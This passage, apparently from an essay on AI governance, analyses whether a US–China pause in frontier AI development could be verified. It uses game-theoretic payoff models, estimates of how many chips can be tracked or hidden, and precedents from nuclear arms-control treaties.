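The game uses the payoffs from the two-by-two table near the beginning: 2.5 each if both countries pause, 1.0 each if both race, and 3.2 for a country that advances alone. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing again, and the cheater gets only 1.0. If the probability of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This falls below the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once q exceeds about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most cheaters.

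Monitoring has to be more effective when there is less time to discover a secret programme. If monitoring would uncover one at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w.

A country gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, but each has to agree to give up 27m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, so this is the upper bound.

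| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

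Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind them, so the date is not a forecast. Changing the example also moves the date a long way. The direction of the effect is more reliable. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the agreement needs faster detection to stay equally safe.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
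|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Shared safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause, from 10% to 6.8% in this example. This makes the agreement worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not fail in month 31.8, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and, from month 31.8 on, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

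The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, which would run past all of these dates. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or ending the pause earlier. Limiting the number of new chips would also help, because the growing number of chips shortens the window, but AI companies would then have fewer chips for serving customers.

### How much detection is enough

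A cheater with a 32% chance of being caught has a 68% chance of success. The agreement holds because governments in the model compare average payoffs and decide not to cheat. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheater would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of Gan's pause, that would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Neither country would therefore pay for the near-certain verification that some people demand. That demand is still reasonable if a single successful cheat would be irreversible.

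Passing the leader's frozen level, which Gan counts as successful cheating, might not be enough to win the race. In one of the simulations, a follower cheats from the first day and passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and in month 39.6 becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating helps the follower in that case only if it can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as a cyberattack.

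Extreme danger can also undermine the agreement. In Gan's scenario of rapid AI progress, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause has a 2.3% chance. A leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to join it to be believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. More danger makes this agreement harder to start because Gan's countries rely on the threat of a race to deter cheating, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes pacing easier.

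Even when monitoring is strong and cheap enough to sustain a joint slowdown, racing remains a stable outcome, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Why close rivals have less time

A follower that does more of its own research catches up faster, so the agreement ends sooner. Gan's agreement can hold only until month 8.0 if catching up takes 9.1 months, and only until month 2.5 if it takes 7.6 months. The chip estimates for China fall in about this range. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would accept that much monitoring at Gan's original price, but at half that price an agreement could at least start.

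If the rivals are equally capable, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts cheating. Inspectors can't discover cheating before it starts, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a cheater needs 12 months of secret progress at full speed to gain a decisive lead, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months are enough, the agreement can't start.

The leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, so a voluntary pact among them would have this problem. A law would remove the upper bound, because it would not need the companies' consent to the cost of monitoring. The United States can also send inspectors into its own companies' data centres much more easily than into China's.

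With a large lead, cheating takes longer to succeed, but the follower may also be less interested in an agreement. Gan assumes that each country would end up with half the control if both raced. If the leader would instead get 55%, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the last possible month falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

### When a laggard exploits a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine a simpler choice, without inspectors. Two countries each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that races is more likely to come first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both. The model has four possible outcomes:

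- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing, the better side usually wins, and a safe win has a value of 1.

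| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | Leader with a 90% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the Subversion case, the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if it pauses and a 33% chance if it races against a paused leader. If losing control has a cost of 2, racing is worth 0.33 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.18, which is more than the 0.10 from pausing. At a cost of 5, racing is worth only about 0.03, so the laggard pauses too. A laggard therefore exploits a pause when it has a real chance of overtaking the leader and too little fear of losing control to hold back. In this example, it stops racing once the cost is above 3.7.

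This model underlies the argument in The New Indian Express that chip controls will not make China hold back. Its formulas support this claim, and even suggest the controls could make restraint slightly less likely. If the controls raised the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 99%, the laggard would race at any cost below 4.1. But if it raced while the leader paused, its chance of winning would be only 4% instead of 33%. Chip controls can therefore protect a leader that pauses, even though they give the laggard no reason to pause too.

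Belief in a decisive victory also encourages cheating. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe win, the laggard would stop racing at a cost of 2.3 instead of 3.7. The New Indian Express observes that an agreement is hardest to reach in a winner-take-all contest, which is how Trump and Bessent describe AI.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is weak for the United States, whose president dismissed the companies' fears. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model also has the countries choose only once, so the leader cannot restart when it finds the laggard racing, although it can in Gan's game. The model may therefore make Subversion look more attractive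 than it would be under an agreement with inspections.

### What inspectors can count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work that real inspectors would have to do into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

They consider the first two technically feasible. Inspectors could gather known chips in monitored buildings, film them, measure their electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared computing jobs to check that the results match. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces nearly all of those chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need.

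Hidden chips are the weak point in a joint slowdown. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. The sizes below are measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for computing power.

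| Size of data centre | Electricity use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four that were smaller. The owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also say that their limit of 10,000 is based on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

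A hidden site of that size could matter. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research needs only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the leader had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, the follower would need the equivalent of 85,000. If these were spread over ten sites, each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Training one model across many sites is difficult, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication between sites.

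Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. One proposed treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips, but a group that small is far below the size anyone can detect from outside.

### Limits on research and speed

Because chip controls do not stop researchers from finding better methods, some proposals would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore watch large experiments and keep track of those people. This would become less useful as AI models took over more of the research.

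A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is even harder to check. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks, from outside, exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Amodei's waiting period partly solves this by replacing the speed limit with dates that an evaluator inside the company could check: when a model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve later ones. But Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and an agreement with China would need inspectors whom neither government could dismiss.

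A rule that is easy to check may achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. He wants a complete halt. That would be more expensive, but in known data centres it would be easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors would only have to confirm that certain chips were off.

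### Treaties that banned what others could see

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to The New Indian Express, it did not ban underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count.

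An AI treaty modelled on the test ban would cap chips, large data centres and large training runs, but not small experiments or new ideas. Critics can object that these matter most, since a better method makes every permitted chip more productive. But rivals can agree on part of a problem before they can verify all of it, as they did with the test ban. A cap on chips would also slow the growth in computing power that makes a long pause harder to police.

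A 1989 American government assessment of START, a later treaty on nuclear weapons, offers a more useful standard than perfect detection. The assessment, which Gan cites, separated three questions: whether a country could collect evidence of cheating, whether the cheating would matter militarily, and whether the country would still have time to respond. A hidden data centre with 1,000 chips might escape every inspection and still be too small to change who is ahead. Nobody knows how long that will remain true, so a treaty would need a way to lower its limits.

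The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either country has agreed to slow down. Starting early would make the hardest task, finding untracked chips, more manageable. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made before tracking began, and the number of those grows every month until tracking starts.
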